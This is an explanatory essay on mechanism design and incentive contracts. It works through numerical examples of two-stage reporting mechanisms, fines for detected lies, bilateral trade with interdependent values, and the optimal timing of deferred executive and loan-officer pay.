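*u*₁(*x*(*r*₁, θ₂), θ₁, θ₂) + *u*₂(*x*(*r*₁, θ₂), θ₁, θ₂) − *h*₁.

The first two terms add up to the true total value of the decision. The report *r*₁ affects them only by changing the decision, and the decision that maximises the true total is *x*(θ₁, θ₂). The best report is therefore θ₁, provided the average charge doesn't depend on *r*₁. The older method replaces the second term with *u*₂(*x*(*r*₁, θ₂), *r*₁, θ₂), the other person's gain as calculated from the first person's own report, which gave the factory owner a reason to lie. Under Mezzetti's rule the neighbour reports the damage after the harvest. The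 first owner nets 30 by running the factory, while the second would lose 30 and so closes it.

The charges can also make the payments balance. Let W(*r*₁, *r*₂) be the total value of the chosen decision as calculated from the reported types. Let W₁(*r*₁) be its average over the second person's possible types, and W₂(*r*₂) its average over the first person's. Mezzetti's charges are

*h*₁ = ½ × [W(*r*₁, *r*₂) − W₁(*r*₁) + W₂(*r*₂)]

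*h*₂ = ½ × [W(*r*₁, *r*₂) − W₂(*r*₂) + W₁(*r*₁)].

The charges *h*₁ and *h*₂ add up to W(*r*₁, *r*₂), which is what the mediator pays out if everyone is honest. When *h*₁ is averaged over θ₂, its first two terms cancel, so the first person expects to pay half the average total whatever they report.

Suppose only the seller of a used machine knows whether it is sound or faulty, and the two are equally likely. A sound machine is worth 80 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and a faulty one is worth 50 to the seller and 40 to the buyer, so only sound machines should change hands. If the parties settle all payments on the day, the seller of a sound machine needs at least 80, and the owner of a faulty one must then be paid 30 to admit the fault and keep it. The buyer would gain 20 half the time and lose 30 half the time.

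Now suppose the buyer takes any machine that the seller reports as sound, uses it for a while and reports what it is worth. The mediator pays the seller that figure less 10, so the seller of a sound machine receives 90. A seller who lied about a faulty machine would receive 30 for something worth 50 to them. The buyer pays the mediator 90 whatever it reports, and gains 10 on a sound machine.

The buyer's payment has to be fixed, because a buyer who paid according to its own report would always report that the machine was worthless. As a result, if the buyer reports 40, the mediator has collected 90 but owes the seller only 30. The remaining 60 has to go to an outsider, because giving it to the buyer or the seller would distort somebody's incentives.

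### Fines for detected lies

Second reports can also let a seller with no information capture the whole gain. Suppose two firms want the same oil field. Each has made its own survey, which independently gives a good figure of 60 or a poor figure of 20 with equal probability. The field's value to each firm is its own figure plus half of the other's.

| Surveys | Chance | Value to the stronger firm |
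|---|---|---|
| Both good | 1 in 4 | 90 |
| One good, one poor | 1 in 2 | 70 |
| Both poor | 1 in 4 | 30 |

The seller sells to the firm that reports the better survey, tossing a coin if they tie, and uses the two reports to calculate the field's value to the winner, which it charges in full. The winner later reports what the field was actually worth. If that differs from the seller's calculation, the seller concludes that the loser lied and fines it.

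A firm with a good survey is tempted to report a poor one. It would then win one time in four, when the other survey is also poor and it wins the coin toss, and would pay 30 for a field worth 70, so lying would gain it 10 on average. The other three times, its rival wins, finds the field worth 20 more than the reports implied, and reports this to the seller. Fining the lying firm more than 13.33 whenever this happens makes the lie unprofitable. The seller then collects 65 on average, which is the field's whole value. Without second reports, a seller who always sold to the stronger firm would have to leave each firm with a good survey a rent of 10, and would collect at most 55 on average.

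Mezzetti calls a rule like this the "shoot-the-liar" mechanism. The full-extraction schemes of Crémer and McLean also leave the bidders with no surplus, but they require the bidders' information to be correlated, and Jehiel and Moldovanu note that the payments may have to grow without limit as the correlation shrinks. In this example, the surveys are independent and the fine is modest.

The scheme's weakness is that the winner decides whether its rival pays a fine. The winner pays the same amount either way, and a firm that expects to face the same rival in the next auction has a reason to report a surprise even if there was none. A single bad result also doesn't prove that anyone lied if a field can disappoint for reasons neither survey could have detected.

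### Paying most of the money at once

Waiting for the second report needn't mean waiting for all the money. The mediator can pay the first person

*u*₂(*x*(*r*₁, *r*₂), *r*₁, *r*₂) − *h*₁

at the time of the decision, using the second person's predicted payoff, and later add the difference between the payoff reported and the payoff predicted. The two parts add up to the original payment, so the incentives are unchanged.

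If everyone is honest, the adjustment averages zero, and it is always zero when luck plays no part. Suppose a sound machine turns out to be worth 120 or 80 to the buyer with equal chance. The seller receives 90 on the day of the sale, then either receives another 20 or returns 20. If the owner of a faulty machine that is always worth 40 claims it is sound, the adjustment of −60 reduces the payment to 30, the same as before.

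This works only if the mediator can collect what is owed. A seller who is paid 90 for a faulty machine worth 50 and then disappears gains 40. Holding back 40 of the price until the buyer reports is just enough to remove that gain, because a seller who disappears then keeps only 50.

Luck also means that the budget balances on average but not in each sale. The buyer's payment cannot depend on the buyer's own report, so an outsider has to pay the 20 that a lucky seller gains, and receives 20 from an unlucky seller.

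### Why tell the truth the second time?

Mezzetti's proof shows that nobody gains by lying in the second round, but it gives nobody a reason to tell the truth either, and the first round depends on truthful second-round reports. If the buyer of the machine reports 100 out of laziness or friendship, the owner of a faulty machine can safely call it sound. Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call this a major weakness and change the payments so that honesty is strictly better than lying.

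Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, use a similar change. Each person pays a penalty equal to

(*v*₁ − *u*₁(*x*(*r*₁, *r*₂), *r*₁, *r*₂))²,

the squared gap between the payoff they report and the payoff that the type reports predicted. If everyone was honest in the first round, the prediction is correct and an honest second report costs nothing, while any other report costs something. The square is only for convenience. Any penalty that is zero when the two figures agree and positive otherwise has the same effect.

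The penalty rewards agreement with the first-round reports, whether or not they were honest. Suppose the owner of a faulty machine has called it sound. The buyer's predicted value was 100, but the buyer finds the machine worth 40. The buyer would pay a penalty of 3,600 for reporting this honestly and nothing for reporting 100, so the buyer confirms the lie. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that truthful reporting can fail in this way when people can see each other's first reports, and their mechanism keeps those reports secret. Secrecy wouldn't help here, though, because the buyer can infer the seller's report from the sale. Secrecy should work better when many different reports could have led to the same decision.

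Mezzetti's original version doesn't have this problem. The buyer of the faulty machine still has no reason to hide what it found, and honest reporting in both rounds remains an equilibrium even if the first reports are public. When the decision reveals the other side's report, it seems safer to give the buyer no stake in its answer than to fine it for disagreeing.

People have a more natural reason to be honest when their second report also settles something they care about. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) describes a market in which participants first report a probability distribution for their type and later report the type they turn out to have. The later report affects both a second decision and the payment, and reporting truthfully is then best whatever the others report. But each participant's cost depends only on its own type, so the market avoids the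 hardest part of Mezzetti's problem.

### Results that nobody sees

The second round also requires that people learn what they got. Someone who buys a watch as an antique may wear it for decades without finding out whether it is genuine. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give the example of a work of art whose value to its owner depends on how others appreciate it, which the owner does not learn by owning it. They contrast this with hiring, where an employer learns how good a worker is. A university that decides whether to grant tenure after several years is in effect running a two-stage mechanism.

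Another approach removes the wait. In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023), buyers first report their private signals and receive rewards designed to make honesty worthwhile. The mediator then publishes what the reports together imply about the unknown facts, without revealing who reported what. Once everyone has the same estimate, nobody's private signal affects anyone else's valuation, so the older method of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves works. Nobody has to observe a payoff, so the approach could cover the watch. However, somebody has to fund the rewards, which are never negative.

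### Who still wants to take part

Even with honest reports and visible results, people may not want to take part. In Myerson's example of a buyer and a seller who each knew only their own value, the mediator had to cancel some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that this is generally unavoidable if payments balance and participation is voluntary. Kunimoto and Zhang cite a later result that extends the problem to interdependent values. When payments are fixed at the time of the decision, efficient voluntary trade is possible only if a single price suits every possible buyer and seller. They ask whether a second round of reports can do better.

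In their example the seller has a type θ₁ and the buyer a type θ₂, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The object is worth θ₁ + γ₁θ₂ to the seller and θ₂ + γ₂θ₁ to the buyer. γ₁ and γ₂, both between 0 and 1, measure how much each side's value depends on the other's type. Trade is efficient when (1 − γ₁)θ₂ exceeds (1 − γ₂)θ₁. Because each type is a single number, efficient decisions would be possible even without a second round if participation and budget balance didn't matter.

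When γ₁ = ⅓ and γ₂ = ½, the object is worth 0.8125 on average to whoever should get it. Before charges, Mezzetti's mechanism gives each side that full value, so the charges have to recover 0.8125 on average.

The seller with the least to gain has θ₁ = 1 and can expect 1.167 from keeping the object. Before charges, this seller expects 1.188 from the mechanism, and so will pay at most 0.021 to take part. The buyer with the least to gain has θ₂ = 0 and never receives the object. This buyer expects 0.5 before charges, and so will pay at most that much. Every type on the same side expects to pay the same charge, so these two types limit what each side can be charged. The two sides will therefore pay at most 0.521 in total, 0.292 less than needed. With Mezzetti's equal charges, the seller with θ₁ = 1 expects to lose 0.385 by joining.

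Kunimoto and Zhang prove that there is a shortfall for every γ₁ and γ₂ between 0 and 1, even if the two sides also agree on a fixed transfer at the start. This is partly because the seller sometimes has to pay a buyer who doesn't get the object. For example, if θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the seller keeps the object and pays the buyer 0.156.

The proposed mechanism therefore requires no payment, apart from fines, unless trade occurs. If it does, the buyer generally pays the object's full value to it, as implied by the two type reports. Whoever ends up with the object then reports its value, and the other side pays a fine if that value contradicts the type reports. A seller who lies about θ₁ is caught whenever the object is sold, and a buyer who lies about θ₂ is caught whenever the seller keeps it.

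With γ₁ = ⅓ and γ₂ = ½, a buyer whose type is above 0.75 should get the object whatever the seller's type is. The seller never keeps the object in these cases, so she never finds out if such a buyer understated his type. All of these buyers must therefore face the same price, which depends only on the seller's report and averages 1. A buyer with θ₂ = 0.9 expects a rent of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15.

The seller gets whatever remains of the gains from trade. In this example, the condition Kunimoto and Zhang need for their mechanism amounts to the remainder not being negative.

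| γ₁ (seller's dependence on the buyer's information) | γ₂ (buyer's dependence on the seller's) | Average gain from trade | Buyers' rents | Left for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ⅓ | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| ⅓ | ½ | 0.146 | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| ½ | ⅘ | 0.163 | 0.180 | −0.017 |

In the first row, every buyer type has some chance of not trading, so any buyer who lies risks a fine and the seller takes the entire gain. In the last row, every buyer with a type above 0.4 always gets the object. These buyers' rents add up to more than the trade is worth, so every seller would rather stay out.

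On a grid of values, Kunimoto and Zhang found that the condition always holds when γ₂ is 0.77 or less. Above that, it fails for a middle range of γ₁, roughly 0.32 to 0.64 when γ₂ is 0.8. A second round of reports therefore makes voluntary trade possible in most versions of the example, including many where no scheme that settles payments on the day of the trade could work.

Even with deferred payments, participation holds only on average when γ₂ exceeds γ₁. In the middle row of the table, a strong buyer who meets a seller with θ₁ = 1 pays 1.75 for something worth at most 1.5, while one who meets a seller with θ₁ = 0 pays nothing. The buyer must also be able to pay the fine. In the middle row, a fine of 0.75 is enough to deter every lie, but that is about what the object is worth on average, so a buyer protected by limited liability might be unable to pay it.

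The failures show that the seller would refuse this particular mechanism, but they don't prove that trade is impossible, since another mechanism might do better. In *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, the published successor to the 2020 draft, Kunimoto and Zhang (2026) claim less for the condition and say more about its limits. Their revised mechanism is an approximate version of shoot-the-liar that achieves "approximately" efficient voluntary trade under the condition. They separately identify when a two-stage mechanism can achieve exact efficiency.

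The difficulty arises because both sides have private information. Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, studied a seller who knows the object's value and a buyer who has no private information, as in the sale of the used machine. In this setting, both Mezzetti's original mechanism and the shoot-the-liar version lead to efficient voluntary trade. The setting fits company sales in which the owner knows much more than the buyer, but not a case like Auris, where Johnson & Johnson had private information of its own.

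*On efficient partnership dissolution under ex post individual rationality* (Galavotti, Muto and Oyama, 2011) considers partners who jointly own an asset and want one of them to take it over. Under the paper's conditions, second reports and fines always allow the partners to split up efficiently, with none of them worse off after any outcome. But those conditions are demanding when a sole owner is selling. In their own trade example, Kunimoto and Zhang find that the conditions hold only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

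In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two people and two assets, again requiring balanced payments and voluntary participation. When the assets differ, they find that efficient trade is possible if and only if ownership is misaligned with how the assets complement each other. An owner's willingness to join thus depends on both what each side knows and how well current ownership already suits the assets.

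The remaining option is to give up budget balance. Nath and colleagues do this in a mechanism for hospitals and outside experts whose workloads and skills change over time. The mechanism repeats the two rounds of reports in every period. Each participant expects to gain the total value of the arrangement minus the value that the others could achieve without them. This is never negative, so everyone is willing to join. But suppose a hospital and an expert can create 10 of value together and none alone. Each expects to gain 10, for a total of 20, so someone outside the arrangement has to supply the other 10.

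## How long to wait before paying for hidden effort

In Mezzetti's mechanism, the second payment is made as soon as people learn what the decision was worth to them. Evidence of hidden effort can take much longer to build up. A loan officer who skips the checks on a borrower may look no worse than a careful colleague for years, and each year the loan survives makes it only a little more likely that the officer did the checks. An employer who wants to reward care has to decide how long to wait before paying.

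In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out the best time to pay. In their model, the agent takes one hidden action at the start, and verifiable signals about it arrive over time. The agent is more impatient than the employer, so delaying pay wastes some value. Limited liability rules out negative pay. The employer must be able to commit to the schedule, because once the agent has acted, both sides would gain by settling early.

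### A bonus for a loan that survives

Suppose a loan has a 0.98 chance of surviving each year if the officer is careful and a 0.90 chance if the officer is careless. Being careful costs the officer 1, and being careless costs nothing. The officer discounts future money at 10% a year, compounded continuously, and the bank does not discount it, though only the difference between the two rates matters here. For a payment in *t* years to be worth 1 to the officer today, the bank must expect to pay e^(0.1*t*).

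The bank pays the loan officer a bonus only if the loan is still sound after a set number of years. With a one-year wait, the bonus has to be 13.81. A careful officer values that promise at 12.25 today and a careless one at 11.25, and the difference of 1 just covers the cost of care. Most of the bonus is rent, because a careless officer usually collects it too.

A loan has a 0.48 chance of surviving seven years if the officer was careless and a 0.87 chance if the officer was careful. At that point, a bonus of 5.17 is enough to induce care.

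| Years of waiting | Bonus if the loan survives | Value today to a careful officer | Expected cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.81 | 12.25 | 13.54 |
| 3 | 6.36 | 4.44 | 5.99 |
| 5 | 5.26 | 2.88 | 4.75 |
| 7 | 5.17 | 2.23 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 5.80 | 1.74 | 4.74 |
| 15 | 8.41 | 1.39 | 6.21 |

Among whole numbers of years, waiting seven costs the bank the least. Waiting six years (4.55) or eight (4.50) costs only slightly more, so the bank need not get the date exactly right. But paying after one year costs three times as much as paying after seven.

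### Why waiting never makes the evidence worse

Economists measure evidence about a hidden action with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a record of results is under each action. Hoffmann and colleagues use the form

L = 1 − (chance of the record if careless) ÷ (chance of the record if careful).

L is zero if careful and careless officers are equally likely to produce the record, and 1 if only a careful officer could have produced it. It is negative if a careless officer is more likely to produce it. After one year, a surviving loan has L = 1 − 0.90/0.98 = 0.08, and a loan that has defaulted has L = 1 − 0.10/0.02 = −4.

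L also measures how much incentive a payment creates. If a payment that depends on some record is worth 1 to a careful officer, it is worth 1 − L to a careless one, so the officer gains L by being careful. An officer who doesn't mind risk should therefore be paid only after the record with the highest L, since paying the same money after any other record creates less incentive. If the bank also paid something when a loan failed in its seventh year, to recognise six good years, it would weaken the incentive to be careful, because a careless officer is three times as likely as a careful one to end up with that record.

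The record with the highest L isn't always the most successful one. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between a short-term approach, which succeeds with probability 1/2 each year, and a long-term one, which succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first year and 5/9 in the second. A failure followed by a success has probability 0.37 under the long-term approach and 0.25 under the short-term one. Two successes have probability 0.19 under the long-term approach and 0.25 under the short-term one. An employer who wants the long-term approach should therefore reward a failure followed by a success, because a bonus for two successes would encourage the short-term approach.

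Waiting can't make the best available evidence worse. For a careful officer, the average of next year's possible values of L always equals this year's value. L starts at 0, and a year later it averages 0.98 × 0.0816 + 0.02 × (−4) = 0. If the loan survives the first year, L is 0.0816. The following year it becomes either 0.1566 or −3.59, which again averages 0.0816. The highest of next year's values is at least their average, so it is at least this year's value. A bank that waits another year also keeps all its old evidence and can ignore anything new.

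Let I(*t*) be the highest value of L that is possible after *t* years. For the loan,

I(*t*) = 1 − (0.90/0.98)^*t*,

which is 0.08 after one year, 0.45 after seven and close to 1 after several decades.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the officer values the whole package at B today. Being careful is worthwhile if B × I(*t*) is at least *k*, the cost of care. The cheapest package has B = *k*/I(*t*), and with an impatience gap of δ a year it costs the bank

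*k* × e^(δ*t*) ÷ I(*t*).

Each additional year of waiting raises the cost of delay (the top of this fraction) by a constant percentage and improves the evidence on the loan (the bottom) by a percentage that usually shrinks. The bank should wait until the two percentages are equal. From the sixth year to the seventh, the evidence improves by 12.2% and the cost of delay rises by 10.5%, so the bank should keep waiting. From the seventh to the eighth, the evidence improves by only 10.0%, less than the 10.5% rise in cost, so the bank should stop at year seven.

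A more impatient officer should get the bonus sooner, and the bonus will cost the bank more. If the gap is 20% a year, the best wait is four years and the bonus costs 7.71. With a gap of 5%, the best wait is twelve years and the cost is 2.85. Sharper evidence makes the bonus cheaper. If a careless officer's loan had a 0.80 chance of surviving each year instead of 0.90, the best wait would be five years and the cost 2.59.

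But better evidence doesn't always mean an earlier payment. If a new test doubled I(*t*) at every date, the bank would pay half as much at the same time as before, because only the growth rate of the evidence affects the date. Evidence that grows faster in percentage terms justifies a longer wait. The cost of care doesn't affect the date either, so an officer whose checks cost 2 should get twice the bonus after the same seven years.

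Late pay is therefore a poor sign of strong incentives. Hoffmann and colleagues also let the agent choose any level of care instead of just two. If loans default at a constant rate that depends on care, the best payment date is 1/δ, or ten years when the gap δ is 10%, whatever level of care the bank wants. With other patterns of default, a bank that wants more care may have to pay later or may be able to pay sooner. This complicates the case for rules that make banks defer bonuses by a minimum number of years.

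### An officer with other offers

The seven-year bonus is worth 2.23 to a careful officer, or 1.23 after the cost of care. If another employer offers something worth 3, the bank's package has to be worth 4 before that cost. The bank could add 1.77 in cash on the first day, for a total cost of 6.26.

The bank can do better by paying the whole package earlier. It must now give the officer 4, and if all of it depends on the loan surviving, an L of 0.25 is enough, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. L reaches that level after about 3.4 years, and the package then costs 5.61. An outside offer worth 9 would move the payment date to about 15 months. When the officer's pay has to be higher, the evidence can be less precise, so the bank can pay sooner.

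Sometimes the bank needs two payment dates. Suppose it reviews its loans only once a year. Survival to the third review gives an L of 0.225, which is too low, and survival to the fourth gives 0.289, which is more than necessary. If the bank pays 61% of the package's value after the third review and the rest after the fourth, the average L is 0.25. This costs 5.62, compared with 5.97 for paying everything after the fourth.

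The payment dates can also be far apart. If the only review came after five years, the best package would be 1.12 in cash on the first day and a bonus worth 2.88 after the review. It would cost 5.87, compared with 6.59 if all pay were deferred. The officer would take the job because of the cash and be careful because of the bonus. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that a contract with a risk-neutral agent never needs more than two payment dates, however the signals arrive.

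### Agents who dislike risk

Even a careful officer has a 13% chance of losing the seven-year bonus. A risk-averse officer would demand extra pay to accept that chance, so the bank does better to divide the reward among several dates and records. Let *c* be the pay at date *t* after a record with ratio L, and let u′(*c*) be the extra satisfaction the officer gets from one more unit of pay. Whenever pay is positive, the best contract satisfies

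e^(δ*t*) ÷ u′(*c*) = κ₁L + κ₂.

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ reflect how hard it is to motivate and attract the officer. The left side is the bank's cost of giving the officer a little more satisfaction at that date. Pay rises with L, so a better record earns more. Pay for a given record falls over time because delay makes satisfaction more expensive to provide, so the officer has to keep improving the record to earn the same amount.

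The same hurdle appears when the officer is risk-neutral but the bank can pay only a limited amount each year. Suppose the hurdle for L starts at 0.2 and rises by 10% a year, compounded continuously. A surviving loan first clears it at the fifth annual review, when L is 0.35 and the hurdle is 0.33, and last clears it at the eleventh, when L is 0.61 and the hurdle is 0.60. The officer collects the maximum at every review from the fifth through the eleventh, as long as the loan survives.

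Hoffmann and colleagues cite private equity funds, whose managers usually share in profits only above a hurdle that grows every year. This is weak support because the model's hurdle applies to the strength of the evidence, not to profit. Investors who could earn a steady return elsewhere would want a growing profit hurdle even if the managers hid nothing.

### Effort that has to be repeated

Most employees have to make an effort every year, which gives the employer a reason to defer pay even when each year's result is known at once. Suppose that in each of two years a manager can work, at a personal cost of 1, to raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If the firm rewards each year separately, it must pay a bonus of 2.5 for each success. The expected bonus is then 2, which leaves the manager a rent of 1 a year. If the firm instead keeps the manager for the second year only after a success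 in the first, the second year's rent becomes part of the reward for first-year success, so the first-year bonus can fall to 1.5.

William Rogerson showed in 1985 how an employer should spread such rewards over time when the agent dislikes risk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* set out a simple version, in which a worker makes an effort in the first period and receives pay in both, and the result appears in the second. Suppose the employer takes a little satisfaction away from the worker in the first period and adds the same amount after every possible result in the second. The worker is just as well off and just as motivated, so at the best contract this change must not save any money. If neither side discounts the future, that requires

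1/u′(first pay) = the average of 1/u′(second pay).

If satisfaction is the square root of pay, then under the rule the square root of the first pay equals the average square root of the second. A worker who will get 144 or 64 next year, with equal chance, should get 100 now, since 10 is halfway between 12 and 8. This worker would like to save some of the 100, because an extra unit is worth more on average next year than now. But savings would make a bad result hurt less and so weaken the incentive to work.

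In a version with effort in both years, pay also depends on past results. After a bad first year, the worker might get 49 that year, then 81 if the second year is good or 25 if it is bad. After a good first year, a good second year would pay 144 instead of 81. Spreading the reward for first-year success over both years exposes the worker to smaller swings in each.

A contract like this becomes hard to write when it has to cover ten years of results. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2011) proposes a simple way to run one. In its model, a chief executive chooses how hard to work each year, can save privately and can inflate the share price at the expense of later years. The best contract in this model works like an account that holds company shares and cash, with a fixed rule for how much the executive can withdraw each year. A bad year shrinks the account, which lowers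 pay in every later year without a formula that lists past results.

In one example, an executive with a $10 million salary can give up a week's holiday to work on a project that would raise the company's value by 10%. The executive values the holiday at 6% of salary, or $600,000. The salary is held in an account with $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, so the project would add $600,000 to the shares, just enough to make it worth doing. If the share price then halves, the account is worth $7 million and the holiday $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to the remaining $3 million of shares. To raise that gain to $420,000, $1.2 million of the cash is used to buy shares.

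When executives' options lose their value, companies sometimes lower the exercise price, which rewards failure. The account restores the incentive by using its own cash to buy shares, so the executive gets nothing extra. If the share price halves again, the executive has $4.9 million, compared with $5.5 million if the account had not bought shares.

Keeping a fixed proportion of the account in shares works only if the cost of effort rises and falls with pay. If the holiday were worth $600,000 whatever the salary, the executive would need to hold $6 million of the $7 million account in shares. After a second halving of the share price, the account would hold only $4 million, which is too little to restore the incentive even if all of it were in shares.

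Edmans and colleagues treat trading shares within the account separately from vesting. The executive can reduce risk by selling shares after a good year, but the proceeds stay in the account in case the gains prove false. Vesting also has to continue after retirement, because an executive who could withdraw everything on the last day would have a strong incentive to inflate the share price just before leaving.

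### Should incentives grow stronger or weaker?

In the model by Edmans and colleagues, the share of pay that depends on performance rises towards the end of a career, as Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found in 1992 in data on executives. Early in a career, the reward for a good year can be spread over many later years. Near the end, few years remain, so more of it has to be paid in each one. Gibbons and Murphy instead argued that younger executives work hard to build a reputation, and older ones need stronger contracts to replace that motive.

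Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, find a further reason. In their model, the value of the agent's promised pay rises and falls with results, but limited liability keeps it from falling below zero. If it reaches zero, the agent has no more pay to lose and stops working. Strong early incentives would make the promise swing widely while many years of work were still at stake, so the employer starts with weak incentives and strengthens them as the end approaches. The employer also initially promises the agent more than the outside option as a cushion against bad luck, and a longer contract needs a larger cushion.

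Evidence that incentives strengthen before retirement therefore can't distinguish between these explanations. Testing Bovo and colleagues' prediction about the starting premium might help, since the other two explanations don't imply it.

Hoffmann and colleagues predict the opposite path, with pay becoming less sensitive to performance over time if people with more money mind risk less, as most economists assume. Their agent acts only once, so later pay rewards that earlier decision and doesn't have to motivate new work. Which prediction applies depends on whether the job consists of one big decision or continuing effort.

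The case for a bonus at the start also depends on whether the employer or the agent is more impatient. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2025), in *Contracting with discretionary bonuses*, calculate the best contracts when the employer can choose the dates of a limited number of bonuses. If the employer is much more impatient than the agent, it never pays a sign-on bonus. If the agent is more impatient, the employer often pays one, mostly to agents with modest outside options. As the number of permitted bonuses grows, the sign-on bonus gradually disappears and more of the money is paid later. These are numerical results for particular values of impatience and risk aversion, so they may not hold for all contracts.

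*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) makes the strongest recent case for paying early. An investor backs an entrepreneur's attempt to solve a problem and promises the entrepreneur a share of the value of success. The entrepreneur wants to succeed as soon as possible, so the hidden action is how they work, which can be by developing existing ideas further or by thinking of new ones. Thinking of new ideas takes effort that the investor can't observe. Because the entrepreneur gets only part of the gain, they try too few new ideas.

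A new idea that doesn't work at once can still succeed later, so ideas that come early are useful for longer. If both sides know how hard the problem is, the investor should therefore offer a large share for an early success and a smaller one for a later success. The falling share also puts pressure on the entrepreneur. Wu derives the relation

incentive to explore = current share − (yearly change in share) ÷ (discount rate).

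At a discount rate of 10% a year, a share of 70% that is falling by one percentage point a year gives the same incentive as a constant 80%. This works only if the investor can commit to the schedule. An investor who chose the share again at every moment would keep it constant.

When the difficulty of the problem is uncertain, however, the investor may raise the entrepreneur's share after months of failure. By then the entrepreneur has started to suspect that the problem is very hard and is losing interest in new ideas, and a larger share can keep the search going. In one of Wu's examples, the share falls, rises in the middle of the project and falls again. As long as even a hard problem is solvable, the share eventually declines towards the lowest level at which the entrepreneur would still explore. Wu's solution excludes contracts with a deadline, which are common in venture finance and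 might provide some of the same incentives.

The loan officer and the entrepreneur both act early, but the bank delays payment because it learns more over time about what the officer did. Wu's investor pays promptly because waiting reveals nothing useful about the entrepreneur's choices, since only success is observable and success ends the project.

### How long executives wait in practice

Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, measured how long executives wait for their pay. They averaged the vesting times of the parts of an executive's yearly package, weighting each by its dollar value and counting salary and bonus as zero. An executive who gets $800,000 in salary and bonus and $200,000 in shares that vest after a year has a pay duration of 0.2 years.

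Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure* reports that pay duration at large and medium-sized American companies from 2006 to 2009 averaged 1.22 years for all executives and 1.44 years for chief executives. In an earlier version of the study, *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2012), the shares and options mostly took three to five years to vest in full, but many vested in yearly installments, which shortens the average wait.

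Gopalan contrasts these figures with the length of company projects, typically five to ten years. The comparison suggests that boards pay too soon, but it isn't conclusive, because early pay can be best when a package has to be worth much more than the cost of care. In the loan example, a bonus after 1.44 years is best for an officer whose package has to be worth about 8.7 times that cost. Chief executives have good outside offers, and their pay may well be a similar multiple of the cost of any one careful decision.

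The differences between companies fit the theory fairly well. Pay duration is longer in companies that spend more on research or have more room to grow, where later results probably show much more about effort than early ones. Industries with long projects, such as defence and utilities, also defer pay for longer. Executives with longer pay durations earn more in total. A better outside offer alone should raise pay but shorten the wait, so this pattern suggests that companies differ mainly in how hard it is to motivate their executives. In the model, greater difficulty raises pay and lengthens the wait.

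Evidence is mixed on whether managers wait longer for pay when shareholders have less control over them. Hoffmann and colleagues expect longer waits where control is weak, because managers are more tempted to shirk. Gopalan and colleagues found longer pay durations in companies whose rules protect managers from being replaced, but also in companies with more independent directors, which ought to be better controlled.

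Riskier companies defer pay for a shorter time. Gopalan and colleagues explain this with a model in which the executive chooses both the length and the risk of the company's projects. Long-dated pay leads a cautious executive to choose projects that are too safe, and short-dated pay leads to projects that are too short, so shareholders use a mixture of the two. The loan officer in the first example has no such choice. A bank whose officers chose which risks to take might want to pay them before the seventh year.

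They expected short-term pay in finance, which critics blamed for the 2008 crisis. But finance and trading companies ranked 11th of 48 industries for how long they deferred the pay of chief executives and other managers. The 2012 version had only ten yearly observations of chief executives in that industry, so the ranking is weak evidence about them.

The study also offers some support for the warning by Edmans and colleagues about inflated results. Companies can inflate this year's earnings with accounting entries called accruals, which bring forward income from later years. Companies whose chief executives had shorter pay durations made unusually large accruals, and the link was stronger in small and young companies, whose investors are easier to mislead.

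A chief executive who plans to flatter the accounts might also negotiate for earlier pay, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Gopalan and colleagues predicted each executive's pay duration from the pay of other chief executives in the same city and from movements in the whole stock market. The link between earlier pay and flattered accounts became stronger. The test is valid only if neither predictor affects a company's accounts in any other way, and a local boom or a market crash could easily do so.

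## Instalments when either side can leave or change the deal

A bank can motivate a loan officer with one payment after seven years because the officer's care goes into a single decision. Most jobs involve more than one decision, and employers usually pay for them in instalments. If neither side minds waiting and the employer always keeps its promises, one payment at the end can achieve anything that instalments can. Liu (2026) proves this in *Dynamic Reward Design* for jobs in which the employer can see whether someone works but not what working costs them.

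### Why all the pay can wait

In Liu's model, a worker decides each day whether to work. The cost of working changes from day to day, perhaps because of family duties, and only the worker knows it. The employer cannot charge the worker anything. Suppose it pays *p*₁ for the first day, *p*₂ for the second and so on. Let *U*ₜ be what the worker expects to gain by carrying on from day *t*, counting only future pay and future costs. Now suppose the employer holds every payment until the last day and cancels them all if the worker quits. Carrying on from day *t* is then worth

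*U*ₜ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₜ₋₁,

because a worker who quits also loses the pay for days already worked. No payment is negative, so this is never less than *U*ₜ. Anyone willing to carry on under the old schedule is still willing on every day under the new one. Each report about costs also leads to the same total pay as before, so the incentive to tell the truth doesn't change.

Paying late can also get more work done. In one of Liu's examples, a job lasts three days, each day's work is worth 2 to the employer, and the worker's daily cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2. If the employer treats each day separately, its best wage is 1.5. The worker then turns up half the time, and the employer expects to make 0.75 in total. The best schedule of fixed payments pays only at the end and raises this to 1.01.

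| Days worked | Final payment |
|---|---|
| All three | 4.82 |
| The last two | 2.76 |
| The last one | 1.14 |
| Any other pattern | 0 |

Under these payments, the worker starts on the first day if that day's cost is below about 1.78. Otherwise the worker starts on the second day if the cost is then below 1.25, or on the third if it is below 1.14.

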